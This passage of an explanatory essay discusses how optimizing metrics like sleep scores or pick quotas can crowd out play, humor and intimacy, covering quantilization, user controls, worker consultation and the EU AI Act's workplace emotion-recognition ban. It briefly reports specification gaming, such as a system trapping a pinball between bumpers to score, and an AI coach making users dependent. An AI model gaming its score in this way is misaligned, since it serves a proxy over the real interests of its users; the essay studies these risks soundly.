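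Designers can also make the system pursue its score less aggressively. One method is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a set of ordinary actions, such as things a human might do, and ranks them by how well they are expected to serve its goal. It then picks one at random from, say, the top 10 percent, rather than taking the best one.

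When a quantilizer picks at random from the top 10 percent of actions, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original set, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. If one in a hundred of a human coach's suggestions would seriously damage a friendship, at most ten in a hundred of the quantilizer's would. If it picked from the top 1 percent instead, all of its suggestions could do such damage.

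Quantilization is better at preventing rare disasters than at protecting common pleasures. Suppose a human coach tells the user to stay at dinner half the time and to go home the other half. If the quantilizer ranks these suggestions by predicted sleep, the top 10 percent may all be advice to go home. The quantilizer can give a suggestion at most ten times as often as the coach did, but the coach already gave this one half the time, so the limit doesn't stop the quantilizer from giving it every time.

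*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization in three simple game environments where the score differed from the real goal. In a pinball game, for example, a system could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers that learned from human play did better on the real goal than full optimizers in all three environments, but somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human players in two of them. If coaching is similar, copying good human coaches might protect things the metric misses, such as dinners, as well as quantilization would.

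MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which is a concern for a coach that gives advice every day. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that stricter selection will seem to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is skeptical of weak optimization because restricting everything a system does makes it significantly less useful. The lost usefulness matters a great deal for a system that writes software or does research, but less for a sleep app, whose users may be better off if it pushes half as hard. The paper also discusses limiting how far ahead a system plans, which could stop an AI coach from gradually making its users dependent on reminders. But some losses take months to appear, such as when friends stop sending invitations, so people judging the coach's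 advice would have to anticipate them.

### Time without a score

People can also keep some times and places free of measurement, without having to measure play, humor or intimacy. But turning off a sensor isn't always enough. If the sleep app stops recording at eight on Thursday evenings but still scores the night's sleep, the user has the same reason to leave dinner at ten. The app would have to leave Thursday nights out of the weekly average so that staying until midnight wouldn't lower it. Similarly, a warehouse would have to subtract breaks from the hours it uses to calculate a worker's rate. It would also have to let coworkers take those breaks together to preserve something like banana time.

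Setting aside unscored time can fail to protect play, humor and intimacy because other activities can easily fill it. A user may spend an unscored evening working, and a manager may raise the hourly target to make up for a break.

### How many people use the controls

Few people use controls that let them choose their own goals and switch off scoring, even though such controls seem to respect everyone's preferences. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users change the settings that affect ranking, apart from choosing whom to follow. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that 1 to 10 percent of users opted out of the algorithmic feed.

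Defaults make a large difference. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default. Low use of a control is therefore poor evidence that people like the default. But most people brought the counts back when Meta hid them, so the 35 percent figure doesn't show that users in general wanted them hidden.

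Hiding the numbers may not help much either. In an internal Instagram study, it reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent and had no effect on general wellbeing.

Companies can make controls easier to find. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold with this and similar methods, though if 1 percent of people had used them before, most would still be on the default. Feedback from a few active users can also help everyone else. When Facebook used clicks on the small X that hides a post to predict what people would dislike, ratings of "worth your time" rose by 3.3 percent. Participants in the workshop behind the review speculated that people might one day tell an AI assistant what they want from a feed, such as more silly videos and fewer arguments, but doubted that many users would bother to write full sentences.

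An optional wellbeing mode like the one Anderson and colleagues propose could have the same problem with uptake. Measuring an activity can also make it less enjoyable even when people choose to be measured, as Etkin's walking experiments showed.

### Consulting workers

Employees usually can't ignore a score as freely as app users can, so they need a say before the employer introduces one. They also know things that engineers may not, for example that a new break schedule would end the only ten minutes when a team sits together. Their consent matters too, as it did in the basketball sales game.

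According to a footnote in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, employers who introduce emotion recognition under one of the Act's exceptions must also consult workers or their representatives, as EU employment law requires. Consultation is weaker than a veto, and workers may disagree. For example, someone who wants to finish early may prefer a schedule that a more sociable colleague hates.

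The guidelines also mention an EU directive on platform work, such as ride-hailing and delivery, that applies from December 2026. It bars platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting data when workers aren't working or offering to work. This legally protects workers' off-duty time from measurement by the platforms, though enforcement will depend on each country.

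### The EU ban on emotion recognition at work

The EU's AI Act goes further by banning AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. National authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission would begin enforcing a broader range of the Act's provisions, including the prohibitions, on August 2, 2026.

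Amusement and satisfaction count as emotions under the law, so the ban covers some systems that are meant to help. Under the Commission's guidelines, an employer may not use emotion recognition to assess wellbeing, motivation or job satisfaction, or to detect burnout. The guidelines also rule out software that infers a team's emotional tone from voices and faces on video calls, even if its purpose is to prevent conflict. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers only threats to life and health.

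Other measurements remain legal under this ban:

- Software may analyze the tone of written text, because text isn't biometric data.
- Software may detect fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state.
- A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, as long as the system doesn't conclude that they are happy.
- A call center may track its customers' emotions.

An employer could therefore still score the cheerfulness of office chat messages, and employees could still add jokes to raise the score. Hitachi's happiness sensor is a harder case. Under the guidelines, the ban covers inferring emotions from body movements, but Hitachi calculates a result for a group, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the Act's definition of emotion recognition seems to exclude groups. The Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers moods, or tools such as meeting transcribers that infer emotions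 only as a secondary function. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

The ban makes it less likely that workers will have to act amused for a sensor. It also removes one way to detect that a workplace has become joyless, though employers can still run anonymous surveys. But the ban doesn't limit how many items a warehouse worker must pick per hour, and that quota probably threatens banana time more than any happiness score does. The Act treats AI tools for managing workers as high-risk, but the EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027.

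### Whether protection is paternalistic

A user who wants more sleep may reasonably resent an app that protects their dinners instead, but most of these remedies restrict the software, not the user. If a coaching app never suggests leaving a dinner early, the user can still leave whenever they like. Nussbaum's distinction is useful because a company can protect the opportunity to play without requiring anyone to play.

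The objection is stronger when someone asks the coach to push them and it refuses. A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum by default and let users lower it easily. The company has to choose some default, and any choice will influence many people, as the like counts show.

Value capture makes this harder. A user may ask to remove the minimum because they now care mostly about the score, and overruling them would take away the control over their own values that Nguyen wants to protect. The app could instead offer a week without scores and then ask whether to bring them back. The user would then decide with some recent experience of the alternative.

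### Harmful jokes and unwanted intimacy

Some humor is bullying, and some intimacy is unwanted or abusive. A rule that kept the number of jokes constant would preserve a running joke at one colleague's expense. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can't represent this problem, because it assumes that more of every feature is better. Harassment can also go unnoticed in places where nothing is measured.

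This is a good reason to protect time and opportunity instead of a quantity of jokes or affection. It doesn't justify leaving these goods to the optimizer, because a system that optimizes a sleep score would discourage cruel and kind jokes alike if they kept people up late. People need separate rules against harm, and ways to report it. For example, the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) describes a ban on AI-generated intimate content made without consent, which took effect on December 2, 2026. The ban depends on consent, so no one has to decide how much intimacy is good for people.

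### When people are ill or lonely

Weak optimization has a drawback for people who badly need what the score measures. Someone with severe insomnia may gain far more from strict bedtimes than they lose in missed dinners. A lonely person may have few dinners to protect, so refusing to optimize could just leave them alone for the evening. De Freitas and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI companion eased loneliness for a while.

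A system could instead optimize harder when a person needs more help. An AI coach might push hard for eight weeks, as in a course of treatment, and then return to a gentler setting unless the user chooses to continue. A fixed end date could also let users stop caring about the metric, as players can stop caring about points when a game ends. A fixed period works less well for loneliness, which may not improve in eight weeks. A company that profits from a companion app also has an incentive to keep concluding that its users still need it.

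### Who decides which goods count

Setting a minimum for play means deciding that play matters more than, for example, solitude or prayer. Nussbaum's list of capabilities is one guide to what to protect, but she wrote it for governments, and a company has much less authority to impose such a list. Asking users what to protect helps, though they will mostly choose from the options the designers thought of.

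Adding a good to the score or setting a minimum for it requires someone to name the good first. Leaving an evening unscored, or stopping the system when life seems to be getting worse, can protect something that nobody thought to list. Someone still has to choose which evening to leave unscored and whose judgment that life is getting worse should count. The user of a sleep app can make both choices, but when a couple shares the evening or a team shares the break, one person's choice affects the others.
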